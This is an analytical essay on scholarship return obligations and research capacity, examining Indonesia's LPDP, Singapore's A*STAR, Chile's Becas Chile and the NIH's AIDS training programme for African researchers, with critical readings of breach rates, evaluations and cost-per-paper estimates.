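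The 44 cases are about 7% of the 600 people examined and 0.13% of LPDP's 32,876 alumni at the end of January. The 7% covers only people who were examined, and the 0.13% is calculated as if everyone LPDP did not examine had complied. Neither is a true breach rate, which would be the share of all people under the bond who broke it.

Whether the 7% applies to other alumni depends on how LPDP chose the 600. Sudarto said its information came from border-crossing records, reports from the public and searches of social media. VOI mentions no rule for deciding whom to examine, and there is no sign of a random sample. If many of the 600 had already attracted suspicion, breaches would be more common among them than among other alumni. Applying the 7% to all 32,876 would give about 2,400 cases, which is probably far too many.

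The low figure could be close to the truth if LPDP checked its whole alumni list against border records and the 600 were the people it found abroad. The other numbers fit this reading fairly well. LPDP knew of 307 alumni on approved internships or further study abroad and another 172 working under its provisions, presumably in permitted overseas posts. With the 44 cases, that makes 523 of the 600. Some of the rest may have finished their service, as Sudarto said was true of some people reported to LPDP. But if LPDP checked border records only after a tip-off, it could have missed many people.

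Even with a complete check, the breach rate should not be calculated from all 32,876 alumni, because that total includes people who studied in Indonesia and had no need to return, as well as people who have completed their service. About two-thirds of alumni have graduated since 2019, and many of them could still leave in the coming years. A lower breach rate for LPDP therefore doesn't show that its scholars are more likely to honour their contracts than NSTDA's in Thailand, where 1.2% of awards ended in breach. The Thai scheme began in 1990, so its scholars have had much longer to break their contracts.

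### The 2026 dispute

Much of the publicity came from a February 2026 social media post in which a former LPDP scholar announced that her child had British citizenship and added that it was enough for her to remain Indonesian herself. *LPDP alumni controversy rekindles debate over return rules* (Indra and Hanung, 2026) reported that the post revived an old argument about the return rule. Attention then turned to her husband, who had taken a master's degree and a doctorate on LPDP money. RRI's *Former LPDP Scholarship Awardees Blacklisted After Viral Controversy* says LPDP summoned him to explain why he was working at a British university. LPDP then began making him repay everything with interest, and the finance minister said the husband seemed to have agreed.

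He finished his studies in 2022 and works in coastal and marine research, according to Arbi (2026), in *LPDP furor*. That field is useful to a country of roughly 17,000 islands, but the bond does not take it into account. He was sanctioned more than three years after graduating, which suggests that LPDP's enforcement depends partly on publicity, although he may have had permission to stay abroad for part of that time.

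Officials defend the rule as a duty to taxpayers. VOI's *Polemik Alumni Hina Negara, Dirut LPDP Tekankan Tanggung Jawab Moral Penerima Beasiswa* reports that Sudarto stressed the moral responsibility of people who study on public money. *Wamenkeu Tegaskan Beasiswa LPDP Bukan Giveaway, Minta Awardee Kembali Mengabdi ke RI* (Ariesta, 2026) reports that deputy finance minister Nur Kholisoh made the same case to 214 new scholars in November 2026. She called the award a trust from the Indonesian people and said that many taxpayers never get the chance to attend university or go abroad.

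This is a strong argument that scholars owe something, but it is less clear that they are obliged to come home. Someone who repays the full cost with interest has returned the taxpayers' money, but cannot give back the scholarship place, which might have gone to someone who would have come home.

The Jakarta Post's *What we owe each other* (2026) takes the opposing view that scholars' service should count in any country. Arbi, who also studied in Britain on a scholarship, thinks the return requirement may hold Indonesia back internationally. The higher education minister, Satryo Soemantri Brodjonegoro, had gone further in November 2024. He said LPDP scholars could work anywhere because Indonesia might not yet have enough opportunities for them, according to SEAToday's *Government*. LPDP, which belongs to a different ministry, kept its return requirement.

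Impact is a better aim than presence, but it is much harder to check. LPDP can look up whether someone has crossed the border. To judge impact, it would have to decide whether a scientist in Britain who gives occasional online lectures has done enough for Indonesia, and everyone abroad would have a reason to exaggerate their contribution. People who favour the impact test are claiming that d, the contribution from abroad in the formula for net gain, is large, which is surely true of some scientists. LPDP could let them count joint projects with Indonesian laboratories, or Indonesian students they supervise, towards their service. It already shows some flexibility. Sudarto said that if someone were helping to develop vaccines at a major international institution, LPDP would ask them for a clear commitment before imposing sanctions.

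LPDP also does not promise work to the scholars it requires to return. Sudarto said on 25 February that the agency could not guarantee jobs, according to Tempo's *LPDP Says It Cannot Guarantee Employment for Scholarship Alumni* (2026). He said LPDP was talking to industry and to Danantara, the country's sovereign wealth fund, about creating opportunities. It was also preparing a scheme for graduates to spend up to two years in internships or business abroad, partly to give Indonesian industry time to prepare for them. In September 2025, LPDP had told lawmakers that it would link graduates with companies and government agencies, sometimes through bonded service, according to Antara's *LPDP to pair scholarship recipients with strategic industries* (2025). Until such plans create research jobs, returning scientists could face the same shortage as graduates of Chile's scholarship scheme.

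The dispute has led to few changes in the rules. The copy of the guide that LPDP (2025) had online in February 2026 has the same service clauses as the June copy. In April, LPDP (2026) repeated a rule already in place in 2024, that alumni need written consent to study abroad again during their service. Tempo reported that the House of Representatives had proposed letting graduates in certain subjects work abroad. In November, officials were still telling new scholars to come home.

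The bond also requires alumni to protect the good name of Indonesia and LPDP in what they say and do, and those who fail to can receive a formal warning. In March 2026, Tempo reported that several scholars had received warnings after criticising the government and that some had returned their scholarship money. Such warnings could deter researchers whose work involves criticising public policy.

### Research jobs in Singapore

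Singapore's Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR) pays for students to train as scientists, many of them abroad. Unlike LPDP, it runs its own research institutes, so it has research posts for them when they return. Those who leave before the bond ends owe liquidated damages, an amount set in advance by the contract so that the agency does not have to prove what it lost.

A*STAR scholars have a post ready when they return, with a laboratory, equipment and other scientists to work with. This should increase both their own research at home and the spillover to their colleagues.

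The post makes it harder to isolate the bond's effect. A good research job would bring some scientists home even without a damages clause, so a low breach rate would be weak evidence that the damages work. High damages might also keep people who would rather be elsewhere. They would count as compliant, but they might do little research or leave the field once their service ended.

Singapore is also much richer than Indonesia, and in the Fulbright studies, scientists from poorer countries lost the most output under the return rule. If that pattern still holds, a bond would reduce an Indonesian scientist's research output more than a Singaporean's, even on identical terms. Indonesia could copy A*STAR's practice of preparing posts, but it would have to spread the money for laboratories over a far larger population.

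### A survey of African graduates

The University of California, Berkeley, and five partner universities traced their graduates from sub-Saharan Africa and looked for a connection between return obligations and actual return. The Association of Commonwealth Universities' *Do international scholarships lead to 'brain drain'* summarises the results. The researchers had basic data on 2,200 people, invited nearly 1,400 to take part, received 294 completed surveys and also interviewed 100 graduates.

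Among those surveyed, 45% went home directly after their studies and 5% returned later. Another 43% lived abroad, and 7% kept homes in both places or travelled between them frequently. The share who went home directly fell from 65% in the 1970s to about 40% since 2010. A scholarship's return obligation was one of three significant educational factors in the decision to return, along with field of study and level of degree.

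This correlation does not prove that obligations cause return. As with the Fulbright fellows, people who already planned to go home may have been more willing to accept an obligation. Some sponsors also choose people with a job waiting, such as government employees on study leave, who might return for the job even without a contract.

The sample adds further doubt because only about one in five of the people invited replied, and the universities had incomplete records of their African graduates. If people who felt close to home were more likely to reply, the survey would overstate return. The trend over time is also imprecise. If the 294 people were spread evenly over five decades, there would be about 60 in each, and chance alone could move a figure of 65% by around 12 percentage points in either direction. The fall in direct return does not show whether obligations became weaker, because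 jobs and politics in Africa changed over the same period. Some recent graduates may still go home later.

The survey also bears on the Indonesian argument about impact. Its figures suggest a large difference between graduates at home and those abroad, although its summary concludes that graduates keep contributing to their home countries wherever they live. Of all the graduates, 60% said their job was related to African social and economic development, and only 26% of that group lived in the diaspora. If the same people answered both questions, about 36% of graduates living abroad had such a job, compared with roughly 80 to 90% of those at home. Graduates were describing their own work, and almost any job in Kenya might seem relevant to Kenya's development. Still, the gap is a reason to ask people who want to serve abroad for evidence of impact.

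### Research output

LPDP publishes more about its alumni's jobs than about their research. According to slides from LPDP (2026), 41% of alumni were working as teachers, other education staff, lecturers or researchers at the end of March. This figure does not separate researchers from schoolteachers, and it does not measure papers, grants won or students trained. LPDP has also funded 3,861 research projects from a separate endowment, but it did not say in its February statement how many were led by returning scholars.

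No published study seems to link either LPDP's or A*STAR's bond to research output. LPDP is well placed to produce one, since it has a list of alumni, access to border records and its own research grant records, which it could match with publication databases. If older contracts still require the extra year of service that newer ones dropped, researchers might also be able to compare people who signed them with similar people who signed later, looking at who is in Indonesia during that year and what each group publishes. The effect of one year may be too small to detect, and scholars who began a two-year master's degree in 2025 would not reach that year until about 2031.

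## Becas Chile and the supply of research jobs

Chile, like Indonesia, pays for postgraduate study abroad and requires scholars to come home and serve. Its budget office has tracked scholars after their studies more thoroughly than LPDP has, by matching them to pension, tax and university records.

The scheme is called Becas Chile ("Chile Scholarships"). The government set it up in 2008 to bring several older awards together. Chile had few researchers at the time. In 2011 it had 454 people with doctorates per million inhabitants, fewer than half as many as Turkey had in 2009, according to Salas Opazo, Riveros Concha and Medrano Vera (2017), in *Informe final de evaluación*, an evaluation for the budget office. Their counts of new scholars by field add up to these totals:

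| Year of award | Doctorates abroad | Master's degrees abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 343 | 461 |
| 2010 | 346 | 537 |
| 2011 | 499 | 633 |
| 2012 | 392 | 518 |
| 2013 | 364 | 462 |
| 2014 | 340 | 424 |

In 2016, 360 of 683 applicants for doctorates abroad and 377 of 1,677 applicants for master's degrees won scholarships in the main competitions. Applicants chose their own subjects. About 41% of the doctoral awards from 2009 to 2014 were in the social sciences, 25% in the natural sciences and 9% in engineering. Education received more doctoral awards abroad than any other subfield between 2008 and 2019, according to Peñafiel, Gaete and Gallegos (2024) in *Evaluación de impacto Programa Becas de Capital Humano Avanzado*. They doubt that this choice does much in the short run for science and technology, the programme's official aim.

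### What scholars owe

As of 2017, scholars who settled in the Santiago region had to work in Chile for twice the length of their award, while those who settled elsewhere in Chile owed only the length of the award. A four-year doctorate therefore meant four years of service outside the Santiago region and eight years within it, the same as in Indonesia.

Doctoral scholars could start their service late, because they had four years of funding and then up to four more to graduate and return. Someone who used all of that time and settled in Santiago would complete the obligation 16 years after winning the award.

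Becas Chile scholars who do not graduate or do not complete their return service must repay the scholarship. The average doctorate abroad cost 19.7 million pesos a year in 2017 prices, so a four-year award came to about 79 million pesos, or roughly $120,000 at the time. Students who win a national award, for a degree in Chile, have to graduate on time but owe no service.

*Radiografía de la formación de postgrado* (Jorquera and Guastavino, 2026) describes an obligation to live in Chile, while the 2017 evaluation describes an obligation to work there, and neither mentions research.

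It is unclear how many scholars have broken the terms. Salas Opazo and colleagues found that neither the programme nor its parent agency tracked what graduates were doing in Chile or had information on why some scholars never came back. Their chapter on cost recovery gives no figure for repayments. Seven years later, Peñafiel and colleagues still had no precise data on scholars who had repaid the money to avoid returning, though anecdotal evidence suggested there were few. Thailand and Indonesia, by contrast, have published counts of breaches or suspected breaches.

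### Early evidence on graduates

Because they had no records to use, the 2017 evaluators surveyed graduates online. Of the 8,395 people who had completed degrees with national or foreign awards, 3,811 (45%) replied. Among those with doctorates, 82.9% had jobs and 59.8% worked mainly in universities. More than 93% of those in work said their job was related to their studies, and more than 88% had found such a job within a year of graduating. Those with doctorates had published an average of eight papers.

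These results are encouraging but probably too favorable. The survey left out everyone who had failed to graduate, and people with good jobs may have been more likely to reply. It also had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of these people would have become researchers anyway.

A stronger sign of research capacity is that former scholarship holders led 51% of the projects that Fondecyt, Chile's main public fund for basic research, had approved in the previous three years. This figure also combines national and foreign awards.

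The evaluators' main criticism was that the programme had become an office for handing out scholarships. It had no definition of the "advanced human capital" it was supposed to create and no priority fields. They recommended an observatory to follow former scholars throughout their careers.

### Narrow winners and near misses

Peñafiel and colleagues' 2024 evaluation compared applicants from 2008 to 2019 who narrowly won a scholarship with those who narrowly missed one, the design that McKenzie had wanted for Fulbright. The cut-off score changed each year with the budget and the field of applicants, so nobody could aim for it precisely. The two groups also had similar ages, school grades and university entrance scores. The samples were far larger than the Dutch study's 76 students. Even the ten-year estimate for papers by applicants for foreign doctorates used 2,270 observations.

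Ten years after the decision, winners of foreign doctoral awards had published an estimated 0.76 more papers than applicants who narrowly missed out. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.63 fewer to 2.15 more, so the true effect could be zero or quite large. Winners also had an estimated 22 more citations, with an interval from 10 fewer to 54 more. Winning an award had almost no measurable effect on the number of Fondecyt grants after five years, but many scholars would still have been studying or only just returning by then.

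The estimates for papers and citations grew over time, and Peñafiel and colleagues think a longer follow-up might find a clear effect. Both ten-year estimates became statistically significant when the team included applicants from about twice the recommended range of scores. The wider range adds applicants to the comparison but makes the two groups less alike, so this result is weaker evidence than the main one.

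This study measures the combined effect of the award and its service obligation, so it cannot isolate the effect of the obligation. Some applicants who narrowly missed an award may have studied abroad with other funding, which would shrink the award's measured effect. Peñafiel and colleagues could not tell who in either group had completed a degree.

Their employment records also covered only formal private-sector jobs, which leaves out public universities. They found no significant effect on employment or pay in those private-sector jobs. For winners of scholarships for doctorates abroad, the estimated effect on monthly pay after eight years was a gain of about 138,000 pesos, but the interval runs from a loss of 151,000 to a gain of 427,000. They argued that leaving out people who worked abroad would not distort the results much, because scholarship holders had to return to Chile.

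### Seven years after the award

The budget office's next study seems to weaken that argument. Jorquera and Guastavino added tax records of freelance work, public employment and university teaching to the private-sector data, and traced scholars for seven years from the date of the award. The table shows where they found the scholars in the seventh year, leaving out small groups who were studying or applying for another award.

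| Position in year seven | Doctorate abroad | Doctorate in Chile | Master's abroad | Master's in Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching in higher education | 38% | 35% | 17% | 16% |
| Private-sector employee | 10% | 17% | 32% | 24% |
| Freelance | 9% | 18% | 11% | 14% |
| Public sector | 5% | about 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Not found in Chilean records | 37% | 20% | 27% | 20% |

Jorquera and Guastavino treat the missing 37% as a potential loss to the programme. The figure is not a breach rate, because a doctoral scholar could lawfully take eight years to graduate and return, and some of the missing people still had time left. Others may have been in Chile without a job. Even if most of them eventually came back, Chile had to wait a long time for their work.

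Scholars who studied in Chile are a useful comparison because they had no obligation to stay. In year seven, 80% of those with doctoral awards appeared in Chilean records, compared with 63% of those who had gone abroad and were obliged to return. This gap of 17 percentage points does not mean that the obligation failed, because it is smaller than the 30-point effect of study abroad in the Dutch study. Students who choose to leave probably also differ from those who choose to stay.

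Chile's two service terms could provide a better test of whether the obligation keeps scholars in the country. After a four-year doctorate, scholars who work in the regions are free to leave after four years of service, and those in Santiago after eight. If departures jump at those points, the obligation is keeping scholars in Chile. If there is no jump at either point, most of them probably wanted to be there anyway. The budget office already has most of the records needed for this test.

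Among the scholars who appeared in the records, about 60% of those with foreign doctorates taught in higher education, compared with 44% of those with Chilean doctorates. Scholars with foreign doctorates were less likely to work for firms or as freelancers.

Jorquera and Guastavino did not estimate the effect of foreign awards on pay, because they could not tell whether a scholar missing from the data was unemployed in Chile or earning well abroad. For national awards, they compared winners from 2013 to 2016 with rejected applicants, following each person's earnings before and after the decision. Winners of doctoral awards earned about $300 a month less at first, while they studied, but about $250 a month more by years six and seven. Winners of master's awards eventually earned about $130 a month more.

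These estimates count anyone missing from the records as earning nothing. If rejected applicants were more likely to move abroad, the scholarship would appear to raise earnings even if everyone's pay were the same. This could affect the estimates, since a fifth of national scholars are missing from the records.

### Posts without research

These records show hours of teaching, not whether a scientist runs a laboratory or has no time to work in one, so a university teaching post looks like a success in both cases.

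*De investigador/a a docente* (Pizarro Vargas, 2025), a study in a University of Chile journal, draws on individual and group interviews with 14 people who had taken doctorates abroad on Becas Chile awards between 2009 and 2019. Pizarro Vargas chose them to cover a range of disciplines, institutions and job situations, and analysed the transcripts for common themes.

Thirteen of the 14 worked at Chilean universities. Most described moving into jobs that were mostly teaching, with little time or money for research. They depended on public grants that were hard to win and did not guarantee continued funding. One social scientist described managing to do research that was "quite precarious". They saw almost no research jobs in industry.

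Pizarro Vargas traces this to low spending. Chile spends about 0.39% of its GDP on research and development, compared with an average of 2.73% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Business contributed only 0.15% of GDP in 2022. The number of firms doing research rose from 713 in 2013 to 880 in 2018, still too few to employ many of the new doctoral graduates.

Academic posts, by contrast, grew quickly. Chilean universities employed 8,933 academics with doctorates in 2013 and 16,238 in 2023, an increase of 82%. Research spending stayed at roughly the same share of GDP over that decade, and the economy grew by much less than 82%, so research money per academic with a doctorate must have fallen. Chile could employ returning scholars as lecturers but had much less capacity to employ them as researchers.

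A sample of 14 cannot show how common this problem is. People who were frustrated may have been more willing to talk, and the Fondecyt figures show that many former scholars do lead research. The interviews also do not prove that low spending is the main cause. Undergraduate numbers were growing too, and a department that needs lecturers may give a new arrival a full teaching timetable however much grant money is available. A start-up grant like those offered by China's Young Thousand Talents programme would pay for equipment, but it would free up time only if the university also reduced the teaching load.

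The interviews do show why compliance is a poor measure of research capacity. A biologist who returns to Santiago after a four-year doctorate and only teaches for eight years has met the obligation. Pizarro Vargas adds that nobody can currently verify whether the research that scholars do manage to carry out is connected to Chile's development plans. He wants new criteria for judging service, including the quality of scholars' research positions.

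### Government, teaching and firms

One reply is that a doctorate has uses besides research. When the 2017 evaluators supplied the missing definition of advanced human capital, they included people able to develop public policy as well as those able to do or lead research. Jorquera and Guastavino argue that academics pass on their knowledge to students, a benefit that the labour market does not fully reward. The biologist with no laboratory may teach hundreds of undergraduates, some of whom will become researchers.

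The reply is strongest for teaching, where most of the scholars with foreign doctorates in Chilean records work. It is much weaker for government. Only 5% of these scholars were in the public sector in year seven, down from 9% before their awards. In 2013 interviews cited by Jorquera and Guastavino, scientists saw government work as inspecting or penalising other people's projects, with little contact with the scientific community. Social scientists complained of rigid hours and bureaucracy.

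In the 2017 survey, 449 former scholars said they had started companies and 169 said they had registered patents. People with master's degrees started about two-thirds of the companies, while 72% of those with patents had doctorates. The survey doesn't show how many of these contributions depended on the scholarship.

A free scholarship is also harder to justify when most of the benefit goes to the scholar. Jorquera and Guastavino estimate that a typical award holder earns an annual return of 28% on a master's degree in Chile and 13% on a doctorate, counting fees and lost earnings as the investment. They suggest that the government look for ways to share the gains more widely, and the 2017 evaluators wanted it to consider loans in some fields. If Chile wants better-qualified managers and consultants, loans might achieve that at lower public cost.

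### A shift towards training at home

Chile has made its rules more flexible and moved money away from study abroad. By the 2017 evaluation, the government had given scholars abroad more time to graduate and return, and allowed them to work during their studies. The evaluators supported letting scholars at the world's top ten institutions stay abroad longer if their work was connected with Chile and someone checked that it was.

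The change in funding has been larger. In 2024 prices, the Becas Chile budget fell from 85.7 billion pesos in 2011 to 64.3 billion in 2019 and 25.3 billion in 2024. The budget for national awards rose from 47.6 billion pesos in 2019 to 58.5 billion in 2024. Most public scholarship money now goes to people with no service obligation.

The service rule seems to have changed less. In March 2026, Jorquera and Guastavino still gave the service term for foreign awards as twice the programme's length, without mentioning the shorter term outside Santiago. They pointed to foreign models that Chile could consider: Brazil's "sandwich" awards, in which students spend only part of a degree abroad; Colombia's forgivable loans; and temporary research contracts, mainly for recent doctoral graduates.

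Some of the scholars Pizarro Vargas interviewed wanted to go further and move Becas Chile money into Chilean postgraduate programmes. They argued that this would create work for people with doctorates and bring in income that universities could spend on research. The change would probably also keep more graduates in the country, judging by the lower share of national scholars missing from the records. However, fewer Chileans would train in laboratories that have no equivalent at home, and more teaching posts would not by themselves give anyone time for research.

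Of these proposals, research contracts address the shortage most directly. A four-year doctorate abroad cost about 37 million pesos more than one in Chile at 2017 prices. The government could train a student in Chile instead and put the difference towards a contract for a returned scientist who has a post but no time or money for research.

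## African HIV researchers trained by the US National Institutes of Health

The AIDS International Training and Research Program (AITRP) paid for HIV researchers from poorer countries to train in the United States, then helped fund their research when they went home. This funding was meant to avoid the problem that many of Chile's returning scholars described, of coming home to a job with no money for research. AITRP belonged to the Fogarty International Center, the part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that supports global health research and training.

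*Celebrating 25 years of research training to combat HIV/AIDS* (Kristiansen, 2012), a history published by Fogarty, reports that AITRP began in 1988 and trained more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries. At the time, US and European scientists often flew into poorer countries, collected samples and took them home to analyse. Max Essex of Harvard recalled taking samples from Africa and Asia to Boston because local laboratories lacked the equipment and staff to test them. Ken Bridbord of Fogarty designed the programme so that scientists in the worst-affected countries could do this work themselves.

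### Training and re-entry funding

Fogarty gave the money to US universities. *Return on Returns* (Fry and Ganguli, 2023) explains that a senior researcher at a university applied for a five-year grant of about $500,000 a year and had to compete again to renew it. The grant paid to train people from particular universities, hospitals and research centres in poorer countries, usually by combining time in the United States with work at the partner site.

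Fry and Ganguli describe master's degrees and doctorates as the programme's main focus, but in Fogarty's incomplete records, 57% of trainees took short courses or other training that did not lead to a degree. Another 29% took a master's degree and 8% a PhD.

The US universities used several methods to get trainees to return home. Re-entry funding paid for mentored research projects at home, where other money might be hard to find. Many trainees used it to continue their degree projects or start new HIV studies. The universities also relied on visa restrictions, formal return agreements and choosing trainees who seemed likely to go back.

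The obligation seems to have been fairly mild. Kristiansen calls it an explicit expectation that trainees would work in their home countries in return for their support, and neither she nor Fry and Ganguli mention a financial penalty. Trainees on J visas were presumably also subject to the two-year home-residency requirement, because the US government funded them.

David Serwadda, who worked with the programme at Makerere University in Uganda, thought that combining training with research kept people at home. He said that Ugandans on ordinary scholarships came back and asked, "What am I going to do?", and that more of them left again. He gave no figures and had reason to think well of the programme because he was a partner in it, but his account fits what the Chilean scholars said.

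In January 2002 the Fogarty International Center invited applications for a separate set of grants for foreign investigators, which *Nature* reported as an attempt to reverse the brain drain from poor nations. However, *Challenges and strategies for biomedical researchers* notes that while scientists' training abroad is well documented, it is less clear how to help them re-establish themselves when they return to poorer countries. The paper reports on workshops held for these scientists in 2017 and 2018.

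### Two return rates

Fry and Ganguli cite a 2002 Fogarty survey in which more than 80% of trainees had returned home. Njoroge, reporting for SciDev.Net from a conference in Tanzania, described what seems to be the same survey. It covered 187 trainees from 38 countries, and the return rate was 89% for those who had taken master's degrees, 78% for those with PhDs and 68% for postdoctoral trainees. The PhD figure is close to the 76.6% of Fulbright fellows who had spent at least some recorded time at home.

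Return rates varied much more by country. All the trainees from Peru and Thailand went home, but only 64% of those from China and 31% of those from India did. There were five trainees per country on average, so some of these rates must be based on only a few people. Still, such a wide range within one programme suggests that its terms were only part of the reason people returned.

Fry and Ganguli's own data give a much lower figure. They collected the names of 426 Africans who had completed long-term training in the United States between 1988 and 2014, and searched for them in Scopus, a database of academic publications. They found 244 (57%) who later published from their home countries.

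Most of the gap probably arises because the two figures measure different things. The survey counted everyone who went home, whereas Fry and Ganguli counted only those who went home and published. If 80% of the 426 returned, that would be about 340 people, of whom nearly 100 do not appear in the database. They may have gone into government, treated patients or published only in local journals. The two groups also differ, because the survey included Asians and Latin Americans and took place 12 years before the last of the 426 graduated.

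Kristiansen's interviews suggest that some of the missing people may work in government or private companies. Christopher Whalen of Case Western Reserve University said that 95% of the more than 65 graduate trainees from his programme were back in Uganda, but his count included people at the Ministry of Health and in private companies. Christopher Beyrer of Johns Hopkins visited Malawi and found that the health minister and the heads of the national AIDS and immunisation programmes had all trained through AITRP. People in such posts can do a great deal about HIV without writing a paper, but for research capacity, 57% is a more useful figure than 95%.

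The 244 were also concentrated in a few countries. Kenya had 73 and Uganda 61, while Nigeria, which has a far larger population than either, had five.

### Measuring the effect on colleagues

Fry and Ganguli studied whether returnees changed the work of scientists who had never left. They linked 179 of the 244 returnees to colleagues who had published from the same institution in the three years before the returnee graduated. The other 65 had gone to institutions that were too small or had nobody publishing in a related field.

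They then limited the comparison to scientists who had already published on neglected tropical diseases, which they define broadly to include HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. This left 2,519 scientists at institutions that received a returnee and 33,016 at African institutions that did not. They matched the two groups on career age and on papers published in each of the five years before the return. In the year before the return, scientists at institutions that received a returnee averaged 0.79 papers each, and those at the other institutions averaged 0.81.

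Fry and Ganguli used difference-in-differences, measuring how each scientist's output changed from its earlier level. This removes permanent differences in ability or university quality from the comparison.

As a second check, Fry and Ganguli compared the 2,519 scientists with 2,981 at the same institutions who worked in other fields, such as heart disease or nutrition. The table gives both sets of estimates, with the percentages as Fry and Ganguli interpret them.

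| Outcome for colleagues | Yearly average | Compared with similar scientists elsewhere | Compared with other fields at the same institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 0.73 | +5.3% | +15.3% |
| HIV papers | 0.23 | +8.7% | +10.8% |
| Papers with a foreign co-author | 0.38 | +8.6% | +15.3% |
| Papers without a foreign co-author | 0.35 | −2.7% (not significant) | +1.9% |
| Any last-authored paper | 9.8% of scientists | −0.3 points (not significant) | +1.3 points |
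| Any policy document citing their work | 6.3% of scientists | +3.7 points | +7.9 points |
| Any new NIH grant | 0.10% of scientists | +0.15 points | +0.14 points |
| Any new Wellcome Trust grant | 0.10% of scientists | +0.09 points | +0.04 points (not significant) |

The comparison with scientists elsewhere is more convincing than the one with scientists in other fields, because Fry and Ganguli matched the scientists elsewhere on their earlier output. The scientists in other fields had published less to begin with, and any growth in HIV funding over the period would have widened the gap between them and their colleagues in HIV research.

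### Papers, grants and policy documents

An increase of 5.3% is about 0.04 papers per scientist per year. Each returnee had an average of 14 such colleagues, so Fry and Ganguli estimate that one returnee led to 2.7 more papers by colleagues over five years. The 95% confidence interval around the 5.3% is wide, running from under 1% to about 10%.

The percentages are probably too low. Fry and Ganguli converted their counts to a scale that works like a logarithm but allows zeros, then read the results as percentage changes, which is a poor approximation when many counts are zero. For example, they put the increase in policy documents at around 5%, but the share of scientists with any such document rose by more than half, up 3.7 percentage points from an average of 6.3%. For papers, going from none to one in a year is a step of 0.88 on their scale, so the average rise of 0.053 means at least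 roughly 0.06 more papers a year, or about 8%. On that basis, each returnee led to about four extra papers by colleagues.

The total could also be far too high, because Fry and Ganguli counted papers separately for each scientist. A paper by three colleagues of the same returnee would count three times, and biomedical papers often have many authors from one institution.

The new papers came from joining international teams. A returnee's colleagues published more papers with foreign co-authors, but not more without them, and worked in larger teams. At least within five years, they were no more likely than similar scientists elsewhere to be the last author of a paper, which is a measure of leading a research group.

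Grants are a better sign of leadership, because Fry and Ganguli counted a grant only if the scientist was its principal or co-principal investigator. The chance of winning an NIH grant in a given year rose by 0.15 percentage points, compared with a sample average of about 0.1%. This relative increase is very large, but it amounts to about four more of the 2,519 scientists winning an NIH grant each year, or roughly one for every nine or ten returnees over five years. The increase was smaller for grants from the Wellcome Trust, a British foundation. Fry and Ganguli think this is because returnees brought back contacts and knowledge specific to the United States.

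The policy result is harder to interpret. Fry and Ganguli counted documents that cited a scientist's papers, and found increases in those about HIV and those from the World Health Organization (WHO). They concluded that the programme had affected health policy in African countries. But a WHO citation shows only that someone in an international agency used the research. They found no increase in citations by African policymakers, though their database contained so few African documents (an average of 0.0006 per scientist per year) that they could hardly have detected one.

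*RCT Ideas for Science in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Lyons, 2025), a review for the research centre J-PAL, cites survey evidence that people trained through Fogarty's one-year fellowships, a separate programme, influenced policy in their own countries.

### Introductions to foreign scientists

Colleagues could have published more simply because returnees added their names to papers. Fry and Ganguli tested this by excluding every paper that a colleague had written with the returnee. The estimated increase in papers fell only from 5.3% to 5.1%. Only about 1% of the colleagues ever published with the returnee.

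Fry and Ganguli infer that returnees were introducing their colleagues to American scientists. *Bridging the Gap* (Fry, 2022), an earlier study of the same programme, supports this. Fry found that after a returnee arrived, the scientists who began publishing more were those with no existing ties to researchers at the world's top institutions. Scientists who already had such ties presumably had less need of an introduction.

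If so, returnees could be much more useful at universities with few foreign links, where they provide a route to foreign projects. A university that already has strong links may gain little beyond the returnee's own work. Returnees still need active researchers to introduce, and the 65 with no publishing colleagues in their field had none.

Fry and Furman (2023), in *Migration and Global Network Formation*, found that women scientists who moved abroad were more likely to share their international connections with colleagues at home if both countries had high gender parity. They think that where parity is low, people may see a woman as having less standing to act as a go-between.

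The gains could have come from US universities' own research projects rather than from the returning scientists. The universities that trained these scientists were often running projects at the same African institutions. If a US university expanded its work in Lusaka at about the time a trainee came home, local scientists would publish more with American co-authors even if the returnee made no introductions. Few of those papers would need to include the returnee, which matches what Fry and Ganguli found.

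The effect was clear within a year of a scientist's return, which is quick for a new contact to lead to a published paper. Fry and Ganguli respond that biomedical papers appear quickly and that African scientists may join projects near the end, after the grant is won and while the fieldwork is under way. That is plausible, but expansion by the US partner would produce the same pattern.

Sten Vermund of Vanderbilt University told Kristiansen that funding for a programme in Zambia grew from around $300,000 in 2001 to $34 million a year by 2011. He gave part of the credit to people trained through AITRP, whose work made it easier to apply for larger grants. But the US government was also spending heavily on HIV treatment in Africa through the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, and Kristiansen reports that those projects led to further research.

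Neither of Fry and Ganguli's comparisons fully removes this problem. The comparison with scientists at other institutions accounts for the field's growth across Africa, and the one with scientists in other fields accounts for growth at the same institution. Neither accounts for growth in HIV research at only the institutions where US partners were investing. The scientists being compared followed similar trends before the return, which is evidence against a steady expansion that began earlier, but not against one that began at about the same time.

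### The cost of a paper

Fry and Ganguli estimate that the programme cost $9,195 per paper. They asked several of the senior US researchers what it cost to train one person, and settled on about $80,000 for travel, benefits, living costs and tuition, assuming an average of one year in the United States. They divided this by 8.7 papers over five years, six by the returnee and 2.7 by colleagues.

The introduction to their paper describes this as the cost of a paper by local African scientists, but more than two-thirds of the papers are the returnee's. If only colleagues' papers are counted, the cost is about $30,000 per paper. The calculation also attributes all six of the returnee's papers to the programme, although some returnees would have published without it.

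The estimate also leaves out the cost of training people who never became publishing scientists at home. Training all 426 at $80,000 each would have cost about $34 million. If the 244 returnees wrote six papers each and only the 179 with suitable colleagues produced any spillover, the program yielded about 1,950 papers at roughly $17,500 each. If colleagues of those 179 gained four papers per returnee, the cost per paper would fall to about $15,600. Including re-entry grants, which are not in Fry and Ganguli's list of costs, would raise either figure.

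All of these figures are far below the $1.7 million per paper that Fry and Ganguli quote for the United States. That number comes from *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, in which Jacob and Lefgren compared successful and unsuccessful applicants for NIH money between 1980 and 2000. Winning a standard research grant led to only about one more paper over the next five years, an increase of about 7%. They suggest that the effect was small because unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere.

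So $1.7 million is the cost of one additional paper when the scientist has other sources of funding. The African figure is an average, the cost of training divided by the number of papers that followed. If one extra paper is a 7% increase, a successful US applicant published about 15 papers in five years, so the same calculation for a $1.7 million grant gives around $110,000 per paper.

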